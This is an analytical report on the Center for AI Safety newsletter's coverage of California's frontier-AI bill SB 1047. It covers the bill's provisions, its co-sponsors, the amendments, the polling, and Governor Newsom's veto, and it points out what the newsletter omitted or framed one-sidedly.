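# How the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered California's SB 1047, from its introduction to Newsom's veto

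## What was SB 1047, and what part did the newsletter's publisher have in it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. It would have required companies that train such models to test them for dangerous abilities and guard against their misuse. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

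The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco, covered the bill in its AI Safety Newsletter, which it writes for general readers. CAIS also had an interest in the outcome, because its advocacy affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill with two other organisations. In California, this means that the three organisations helped Wiener draft and promote it.

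SB 1047 started in the California Senate, which has 40 seats. The legislature's other house, the Assembly, has 80. A bill needs an author from one of the two houses. According to the California State Legislature's guide, the author sends the idea to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which puts it into legal form. Committees of the author's house then hold hearings and may amend the bill before the full house votes. The other house goes through the same steps, and if it changes the text, the first house must vote on the changes. The governor can sign a bill that has passed both houses, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto.

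### The bill as introduced

The original text of the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", which included models trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total roughly measures the computing power used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number for its reporting rules. The bill also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on the usual benchmarks, since better training methods might reach the same ability with less computing power.

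The bill probably covered no existing model. MultiState's *California's Focus on AI Development*, a summary from February 2024, named OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra as models that it would cover. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the official analysis for a hearing on 2 April, includes an explanation from Wiener that put the largest training runs so far at only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The analysis deals with the 20 March version of the bill, which kept the core duties. Wiener argued that performance rises predictably with computing power. He said tests of current models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so it made sense to begin testing at the next large step up. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that size is a poor measure of risk, because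 a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

The safety duties turned on "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if people could use it to bring about any of these harms, and if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
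- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be crimes if a human did them;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model in order to demonstrate it.

Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for safety. The simplest way was to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had such a determination, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer was then exempt from most of the remaining duties.

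A developer that could not rule the danger out could still train the model if it met certain conditions. It had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on) against theft by sophisticated attackers, and follow federal and state guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that specified its tests and which results would count as reassuring, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not begin training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

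The industry coalition called this a catch-22, arguing that nobody can test a model before training it and that the bill forbade training without a positive finding. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis rejected that reading, and the bill's text supports the committee. A developer had only to determine *whether* it could make the finding, and the committee expected that most would conclude they could not and then train under safeguards. The coalition had a stronger case when it complained that nobody could tell what "industry best practices" included. The committee agreed that the wording was arguably too vague, and Wiener promised to work on it.

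The developer had to test the model again after training. If the results still did not support a positive determination, the developer could release the model only with reasonable safeguards against its use for critical harm, and with requirements for anyone who built a new model on top of it. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, and developers had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours.

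The shutdown rule was one of the conditions for training a model. Until a model had a positive determination, its developer had to be able to promptly stop it, and all copies and derivatives, on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". That wording did not clearly limit the duty to copies the developer held. This mattered a lot for open models, because anyone can download their weights and the developer cannot switch off a stranger's copy. A later amendment narrowed the rule.

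To oversee all this, the bill created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology, funded partly by fees from developers. The division would collect the certifications, issue standards, accredit outside auditors and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would have no power to license models or approve them before release, so the system relied on companies' own certifications and the threat of a lawsuit.

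Only the Attorney General could bring that lawsuit, and had to if there was reasonable cause to suspect a violation. A court could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million by this measure, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could issue an injunction or order a model deleted only after harm had occurred or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. Fines required neither, so a company could be fined for skipping its tests even if nothing had gone wrong. Legislators cut back this pre-harm enforcement, among other provisions, in August. The bill also made affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying. It left existing law in place, so injured people could still sue for negligence.

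Developers also could not stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the Attorney General or retaliate against those who did, and they had to tell staff working on covered models about these rights.

Other provisions concerned access to computing power. Operators of very large computing clusters would have to check the identity and purpose of any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. They and the developers of covered models would have to publish uniform prices. The Department of Technology would plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research on safe deployment and for what the bill called equitable innovation. To illustrate the need for it, the Judiciary Committee cited *The Washington Post*, which reported that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. The Chamber of Progress,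 a technology trade group, praised this part although it opposed the bill. But the bill set aside no money for CalCompute, and the section would take effect only if a later state budget paid for it.

### The author and the co-sponsors

*Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that in California a bill's sponsor is the person or group that brought a legislator the idea or the wording. The legislator whose name is on the bill, who would be called the sponsor in Congress, is called the author. *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023) says that a sponsor's lobbyist has to act almost as an extra member of the legislator's staff. Legislators do not have to name their sponsors, and Capitol staff and lobbyists told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that many refuse to. Senator Scott Wiener's office publicly listed three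 organisations as sponsors of SB 1047, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and separately listed three fellow senators as coauthors.

SB 1047 departs a little from the usual pattern, because the idea seems to have been Senator Scott Wiener's. He had already put forward a framework bill, SB 294, which his office presented in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* as a plan for testing advanced models and for strong liability for foreseeable harm. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, gave the fullest account of what came next in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. He said Wiener became interested through conversations in San Francisco, put out a bill of intent, and looked for organisations that could help turn it into detailed legislation. The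 three co-sponsors then put "additional technical meat on the bones", while Wiener stayed closely involved in the details.

Opponents gave a different account. After the veto, From the New World, a newsletter whose author belonged to an advocacy group opposed to the bill, reported that CAIS had written it. Calvin had good reason to credit the senator, but the existence of SB 294 supports his account of the order of events. The two accounts of the drafting differ less than they seem to, because Calvin himself said the Action Fund helped write the detailed provisions, though not alone.

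Each group's contribution is harder to establish, but their letters to the Judiciary Committee show at least what each cared about. CAIS based its argument on catastrophic risk. It cited the 2023 statement it had organised, in which hundreds of researchers and industry leaders called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also cited a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that it was "no longer obvious" that the next systems would be unable to cause catastrophic harm. The blog Astral Codex Ten guessed that CAIS supplied technical expertise, which fits Calvin's account.

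Encode Justice is a youth organisation that campaigns on AI and was founded by teenagers. In its letter, the group stressed that the duties would apply to a few very expensive models and would not burden small startups. Later in the year it brought in allies from outside AI. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, credited it with recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. He complained that many of them simply disliked AI.

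Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with economic power, backed the bill for different reasons. Its letter said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and defended the pricing rules as help for smaller firms. Its press release of 8 February, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), presented SB 1047 primarily as the bill that would create CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten goes further, saying that the group came up with CalCompute and that "some kind of deal" merged its wish list with that of the AI safety advocates. The blog says its account of the campaign relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Although the press release confirms the group's priorities, no named source confirms a deal.

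### CAIS, its Action Fund and the newsletter

CAIS and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are separate legal bodies. CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which allows only limited lobbying. The Action Fund, which describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organisation, comes under section 501(c)(4), which has no such limit. It was young and small when the bill appeared. According to the nonprofit database Cause IQ, it formed in July 2023, had two employees and spent about $139,000 that year. Siviq, a similar service, puts its 2024 spending at about $2.4 million. The 2023 figure covers only part of the year, and the 2024 figure includes work unrelated to SB 1047. CAIS itself took in $10.2 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

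CAIS and the Action Fund were not always clearly distinguished in public. The Judiciary Committee's analysis names the Action Fund as co-sponsor on its first page and "the Center for AI Safety" further on. Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who founded CAIS, was involved in the research, the lobbying and the newsletter. According to Astral Codex Ten, his projects include several lobbying efforts, and he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics of the bill called it a conflict of interest. He also shares the byline of the newsletter's issue 40, of 21 August 2024, with Corin Katzke, Julius Simonelli and Alexa Pan (Katzke, Simonelli and colleagues, 2024). Katzke was still writing for the newsletter in September 2025, when he announced in issue 63, Center for AI Safety's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, that he was leaving for law school.

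The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes the newsletter on the platform Substack. Each issue opens with a note that readers need no technical background, and a typical issue has a few short news stories followed by links. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, issue 42 of 1 October 2024, thanked "more than 20,000" subscribers, and by April 2026 the newsletter's web page listed over 44,000. CAIS also posts the issues on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place. Readers on those forums probably already knew CAIS and its aims, while Substack subscribers may not have.

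CAIS told its readers about the connection. Issue 31, the first to cover the bill, included a note in parentheses: "The bill was co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund." Issue 42 had a similar note. Neither note explained what a co-sponsor does in California. A reader who knew the word from Congress could easily have taken it for a formal endorsement and not learned that the publisher's affiliate had helped write the bill.

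## What did the newsletter tell its readers before the veto?

CAIS published eleven issues of the newsletter between the bill's introduction and the veto, and seven of them mentioned SB 1047. Issues 31 and 40 each ran a full story on the bill, and the other five included a sentence or a link.

### The case for binding rules, February to May

In issue 31, of 21 February, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) based its case for SB 1047 on the plans several AI companies had already published for managing the dangers of stronger models. The bill would make such plans a legal duty. CAIS argued that voluntary plans were not enough because commercial pressure pushes companies to go back on them. It pointed to OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure, and to Microsoft and Facebook, which had fired their responsible-AI teams. It also thought California could test policies that other governments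 might later adopt, since so many leading developers are there.

These examples only partly support the argument, because they show companies changing their priorities but not breaking a published safety plan of the kind the bill would have required. CAIS had a better example by 1 May, when it reported in *AI Safety Newsletter #34* on commitments that AI companies had made to the British government the previous November. Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. CAIS concluded that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. It welcomed "a bill" in California, without giving its number, as one of the efforts to make such commitments binding.

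Issue 31 said the bill was limited because companies would certify their own compliance and because it would apply only to developers in California. The second point was probably a mistake, since the bill defined developers by the models they trained, not by where they were based. Issue 40 said the bill would apply to all companies doing business in the state, but did not mention the earlier statement. Issue 31 also quoted no opponents, and it gave the maximum fine as 30 percent of a model's development cost without mentioning the 10 percent limit for a first violation.

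On 8 May, a coalition that included the software industry association SIIA (2024) asked the Senate Appropriations Committee to reject the bill. The coalition objected to requiring developers to make a safety finding before training, and said the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The committee's hearing was set for 16 May.

That month, CAIS ran a story about lobbying in Washington in *AI Safety Newsletter #35*. The story did not mention SB 1047, the California bill that the CAIS Action Fund was co-sponsoring and industry groups were lobbying against. It cited figures from Time magazine showing that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. It also cited Politico's reporting that IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch were among those spending tens of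 millions of dollars to block strict safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported regulation in public, reportedly argued for permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings. A note at the end disclosed that the Action Fund also lobbies, and invited potential donors to get in touch.

The state Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. CAIS did not report the vote. Nine days later, *AI Safety Newsletter #36* linked to an explanation of SB 1047, which it called "a new bill in the California Legislature", although the bill was more than three months old.

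The lead story of issue 36 continued the argument from February. Sixteen technology companies had just agreed in Seoul to assess the risks of their models and set limits on them. CAIS called such commitments useful but insufficient, because companies could break them "without serious repercussions". A reader who reported experience with voluntary commitments in other industries disagreed in the comments. The reader wrote that a company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, and may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. Voluntary rules are also often the first step towards a law. This is a fair correction, since CAIS had treated unenforceable commitments as if breaking them had no consequences. But the British case shows that the consequences can be too small to change what companies do.

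### Passing mentions in June and July

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. On 18 June, *AI Safety Newsletter #37* listed several reasons to doubt the company's support for safety policy, including that it had joined TechNet, a lobbying group that formally opposed SB 1047. The story did not mention that CAIS's own affiliate co-sponsored the bill.

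*AI Safety Newsletter #38*, published on 9 July, next mentioned SB 1047 in a story about the US Supreme Court. The court had ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. CAIS argued that legislators would now have to write laws specifically about AI, and gave SB 1047 as an example. The example does not fit very well, because *Chevron* concerned the powers of federal agencies, and a California law enforced by the state's Attorney General would not restore any of them. The same issue linked to an article on the opposition of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, followed by Wiener's reply.

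CAIS did not mention the bill in issues #32 (March), #33 (April) or #39 (late July) of its *AI Safety Newsletter*.

Meanwhile, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill removed the exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe, by then called the "limited duty exemption". They also added outside audits from 2028 and allowed the planned Frontier Model Division to update the definition of a covered model from 2027. CAIS had told readers in February that models no more capable than known safe ones would be exempt, and it never told them that this had changed.

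### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August, with substantial amendments. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* led with the bill and gave more space to Anthropic's position than to any other company's.

Anthropic (2024) had written to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, on 23 July. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if legislators made all its proposed changes. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, because it thought nobody yet knew what standards a safety plan should meet. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

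Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence. Each developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly enforce the requirements that companies publish their plans and not misrepresent whether they followed them. If a weakness in the plan then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic compared this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. The laptop's maker could not have prevented that, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

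CAIS left out this reasoning and listed four of the requests, followed by "and so on". It described the first one inaccurately, saying Anthropic wanted no civil penalties unless a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Anthropic would also have let the state act against companies that failed to publish or implement a plan, or that made materially false statements about one. CAIS's description is closer to what the committee adopted than to Anthropic's request.

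The story said the amendments were "significant" and responded to Anthropic among others, but not what they were. The four requests fared as follows.

| Anthropic's request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Greatly narrow pre-harm enforcement | Partly met. Fines for breaking the safety duties now required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm. |
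| Eliminate the Frontier Model Division | Partly met. The division disappeared, but some of its powers moved to the state's Government Operations Agency. |
| Eliminate identity checks on customers buying large amounts of computing power | Refused. |
| Remove criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury" | Met on perjury. Developers would no longer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. |

Legislators also refused two Anthropic requests that CAIS did not list. The company wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and narrower protection for whistleblowers.

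CAIS told readers that Anthropic had "not yet weighed in on the changes". Anthropic (2024) did so the same day, in a letter to Governor Newsom dated 21 August. It called the new text "halfway between" its own version and the original, and said it now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain.

Anthropic's reasons partly support the argument that CAIS had been making since February. Anthropic wrote that some companies still had no safety plan and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about their plans or test results. The bill would require every covered developer to have a plan and be honest about it. Anthropic also thought that linking liability to the quality of the plan would encourage companies to invest in better ones.

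Anthropic still had two main concerns. First, the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for the auditors that developers had to hire, and those auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague duty of "reasonable care". Anthropic thought this would probably work out, but feared it could bring back some of the prescriptive enforcement the amendments had removed. Second, the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had "underrated" the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

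The newsletter never reported this letter before the veto. A wish to help the bill cannot explain the omission, because the letter came from a company that would have to comply with the bill, which made it one of the most useful endorsements the bill could have had.

### Did the bill threaten open models?

Issue 40 also addressed critics' claim that the bill's shutdown rule would make it impossible to release open models. The Center for AI Safety replied that the rule covered only models that the developer controlled, and so did not prevent open models. The center attributed the critics' claim to "academics who have received funding from a16z" (Andreessen Horowitz), but did not name the academics.

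CAIS was right about the shutdown rule itself by August. The amended bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

CAIS did not mention another objection from critics, that a developer who published a model's weights might be liable for harm done with copies other people had modified. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor the models' *derivatives*, which included modified copies, posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A developer that has published the weights can't watch for misuse or block a user, as it could if it sold access to the model over the internet. Someone could remove the safeguards with a little extra training, called fine-tuning.

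The newsletter's own reporting shows why this was a serious worry. In March, CAIS had described a technique for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, but it conceded that fine-tuning could restore the knowledge and concluded that the technique did not reduce the risk from open models. If no safeguard survives modification, the only way to take reasonable care with a sufficiently dangerous model may be not to publish it.

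Supporters could reply that the bill required developers to take reasonable care and did not make them responsible for every misuse. The harm also had to be catastrophic, and the model had to contribute materially to it. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would become the developer responsible for the new version. In July, Anthropic had asked for a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, to spare smaller companies the bill's duties. People injured by a modified model could already sue its original developer for negligence, and Anthropic described the amended bill as clarifying existing law on this point.

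These replies answer the claim that the bill would have banned open models, but they don't show that it would have had no effect on them. A developer whose model could help cause mass casualties after cheap modification would have had a strong legal reason to keep the weights private. Supporters might well have considered that a benefit, but CAIS answered only the weaker objection, and a reader could easily have concluded that it was the only one.

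### The polls

The Center for AI Safety wrote in issue 40, "While industry has raised concerns with the bill, public opinion favors SB 1047." It reported that 66 percent of California voters did not trust technology companies to prioritise AI safety on their own and that 82 percent supported the bill's core provisions. The story omitted the pollster's name and the poll's question wording, dates and sample size.

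The first figure doesn't measure support for the bill, since a voter can distrust technology companies and still prefer a federal law or a different state law. The second comes closer, but support for a bill's provisions can be higher than support for the bill itself, especially if the question describes the benefits and leaves out the drawbacks. Without the question's wording, a reader could not tell whether voters had heard any argument against SB 1047.

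Another poll is a better test because supporters and critics of the bill agreed on its wording. It found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. The figure CAIS printed for the core provisions was 20 points higher, but the two questions were different, so the gap is not an exact measure of bias. CAIS was right that most voters who had an opinion supported the bill. But its figures made the public look closer to unanimous than it was, and many respondents had probably heard little about SB 1047 before being polled.

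### Who was for it and who was against it

Issue 40 presented the supporters as experts and the opponents as industry. The supporters it named were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI. The four had written a joint letter in favour of the bill. The issue gave one sentence to the argument of the main opponent, Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would stifle innovation, shut down small businesses and let China take the lead.

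This account left out the Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill. On 19 August, two days before the issue appeared, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California Assembly. They said the latest amendments added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill was built. They had already written to Newsom on 15 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter to Newsom cited an earlier letter to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, and a 13 August statement by Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and had also criticised the bill.

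Opposition from fellow Democrats mattered because Newsom could not dismiss it as easily as a complaint from investors. CAIS told readers that his decision was "still up in the air", but gave them little idea of why a Democratic governor might veto a bill from his own party.

The Assembly voted on the bill on 28 August, though Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) had given the date as 20 August. The bill passed by 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate then had to approve the Assembly's changes, and did so by 29 to 9, according to the office's release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

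On 11 September, CAIS reported in two short sentences among the links in *AI Safety Newsletter #41* that the California legislature had passed SB 1047 and that the bill was on its way to Newsom. The newsletter gave no vote counts and had not reported the May vote either, so its readers could not see that the number of senators voting no had grown from one to nine, even though the amendments had made the bill milder. The issue's other links on SB 1047 were all to supporters: a list of academics, more than 100 employees of leading AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and experts who thought the bill could strengthen European regulation.

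### Disclosure

Seven issues mentioned the bill, and the two with full stories disclosed that the CAIS Action Fund was a co-sponsor. Disclosure mattered most in those two. A one-line link, like the one in issue 36, hardly needs a statement of interest. Issue 37 should have included one, because in it CAIS criticised a company for joining a group that opposed the bill its own affiliate was co-sponsoring.

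In issue 31, the disclosure was a separate note. In issue 40, it was a brief mention in the third paragraph that the bill "is cosponsored by CAIS Action Fund", in a sentence that went on to describe the bill's aims. The Center for AI Safety did not explain there how it was related to the Action Fund or mention the other two co-sponsors.

At least one reader missed the disclosure. In a comment under issue 40, the reader recalled hearing that people at CAIS had been involved in the bill and suggested that "maybe that should be clarified when writing about it". The reader admitted to skimming and to usually disagreeing with CAIS. One comment doesn't show how many people missed the disclosure, but a separate note would have helped readers who skim.

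The story's wording signaled more clearly where CAIS stood. It used neutral verbs for the critics, who "argue" that the bill would do harm, but said that Wiener "rightly observes" that many of them misunderstand it. An advocacy group is entitled to say that its ally is right, but the story's opening described it as an examination of the bill's current state, including the debates and the industry's opposition. A reader who missed the brief mention of the Action Fund would have taken "rightly" as an outside observer's judgment.

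## How did the newsletter explain the veto, and does the explanation hold?

Two days after the veto, CAIS opened *AI Safety Newsletter #42* with an account of just over 200 words. It called SB 1047 "the most ambitious legislation to-date" for regulating frontier models, the most advanced AI models. CAIS summarized the governor's objection in one sentence: "Newsom states that SB 1047 is not comprehensive enough." It then quoted two passages from his letter to the state Senate. In the first, he complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In the second, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

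The rest of the story covered reactions to the veto. Wiener called it a "missed opportunity" and said that "we are all less safe as a result", and the newsletter linked to statements from the other sponsors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrated. So did Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway, whom CAIS described as major donors to Newsom with financial interests in AI companies.

CAIS did not answer any of Newsom's arguments or draw any lessons from the defeat. It also did not claim that the donors had influenced him, though a reader could easily infer that from the detail about their money.

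### The reasons Newsom gave

The word "comprehensive" comes from a press release, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which faulted the bill for not being "a flexible, comprehensive solution". It does not appear in the letter that CAIS quoted, Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), issued the same day. The newsletter's summary therefore had a basis, but it gave only half of Newsom's case, which was that the bill covered too few models and was too strict with the ones it covered.

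Newsom began with the size test, writing that the key question was whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its "actual risks". He said smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. CAIS quoted his phrase "false sense of security" but left out the sentence about small models, which gave his reason for it.

The argument has some technical basis. Ashwinee Panda, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the veto, pointed out that developers increasingly use large models to train small ones, so dangerous abilities would start to appear in small models too. But the argument is a strange reason to veto a bill. The industry coalition had made the same point in the spring to attack the threshold, not to ask for a lower one. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader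 one, which seems right.

Newsom's next argument was about how people use a model. Two reporters quoted by Mowshowitz gave the example that a small model may help run an electrical grid while a large one handles customer service. Newsom concluded that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. CAIS quoted the premise but left out this conclusion, in which Newsom complained that the bill demanded too much.

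Regulating by use makes sense for harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the employer decides what the system does. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed because, as Mowshowitz argued, people can use a general model for almost any purpose once it is available. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of terrorists who fine-tune an open model. They would be unlikely to obey a California law on how they use it.

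CAIS omitted Newsom's argument about innovation. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement". Mowshowitz looked for signs of this in the share prices of the big AI companies. He found no substantial movement on 17 September, when remarks by Newsom made a veto look much more likely, or on 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected the bill to hold back the whole industry, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia should have risen. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on the industry as a whole, but much weaker evidence about startups or open-source developers, because harm to them would hardly affect Nvidia's share price.

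CAIS also left out Newsom's demand for evidence. Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he apparently meant a study of how fast AI systems' abilities and risks were growing. He pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies, and said any rules would have to keep pace with the technology. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". They disagreed about the order of steps, since Newsom wanted the evidence before choosing the rules, while the bill would have produced some of it by making developers run safety tests.

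The newsletter's most surprising omission is that Newsom accepted much of the argument for binding rules, which CAIS had been making since February, even though he rejected the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

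### The September remarks and the advisers

Newsom had discussed the bill in public on 17 September, at a conference in San Francisco run by the software company Salesforce. He said he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness", and worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Lazzaro, *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills*, 2024). Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) also quotes him as saying of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that SB 1047 would become law fell from 46 to 20 percent that day.

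CAIS did not report these remarks, although in August it had defended the bill against the charge that the bill threatened open models. The remarks would have helped readers judge the veto message, in which Newsom mentions neither open source nor a chilling effect. In mid-September he worried that the bill would frighten off small developers, but two weeks later he complained that it did not regulate small models. He could hold both views, but together they do not show that he wanted a stricter bill.

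Issue 42 also left out what Newsom announced alongside the veto. He had asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help the state design "workable guardrails". The three later led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its task was to analyse frontier models, roughly the kind SB 1047 covered, and not small specialised ones.

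Li was a contentious choice. Fortune (2024) described her as a vocal opponent of the bill and said her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. An article quoted in Astral Codex Ten reported that Andreessen Horowitz was one of the startup's backers. In August, CAIS had criticised unnamed academics with funding from that firm for their statements about the shutdown rule. Li fits that description, so CAIS had an obvious reason to report her new role.

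### What CAIS and its allies said elsewhere

The CAIS Action Fund was much blunter than the newsletter. Speaking for the fund, Nathan Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. In the same release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry".

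Wiener's full statement included a rebuttal that CAIS did not print. He said Newsom's criticisms were "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that he would have welcomed such input while there was still time to change the text. He told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the legislature.

In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, CAIS founder Dan Hendrycks called it "disgraceful" that many opponents had spread misinformation, and said the fight had shown that some industry calls for responsible AI were public relations. He described this as "a key lesson" for future campaigns. Issue 42 of the newsletter included none of this. The legal limits on lobbying by charities may have made CAIS cautious, though it had still taken Wiener's side in issue 40.

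By December, CAIS was presenting the defeat as a success in building a coalition. In its review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024), it listed SB 1047 under "Advocacy" and disposed of the outcome in three words, "While ultimately vetoed". It then listed the supporters:

- more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies;
- over 180 artists, more than 100 youth leaders and several unions;
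- groups such as the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation;
- "the California legislature" and 77 percent of the state's voters.

More than 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September, and over 7,000 had signed a petition. CAIS gave no reason for the veto and named no opponents.

The coalition was unusually broad for a bill about catastrophic risk. But the legislature was not unanimous, and the 77 percent figure is well above the 62 percent in the poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. The review ended with a request for donations, which helps explain why it dwelt on the bill's support and didn't address why so much support had failed to persuade Newsom.

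### Why opponents welcomed the veto

Issue 42 reported that investors were pleased with the veto, but it didn't explain why or mention that anyone else was pleased. Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing growth and "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Other opponents of the bill had more specific reasons.

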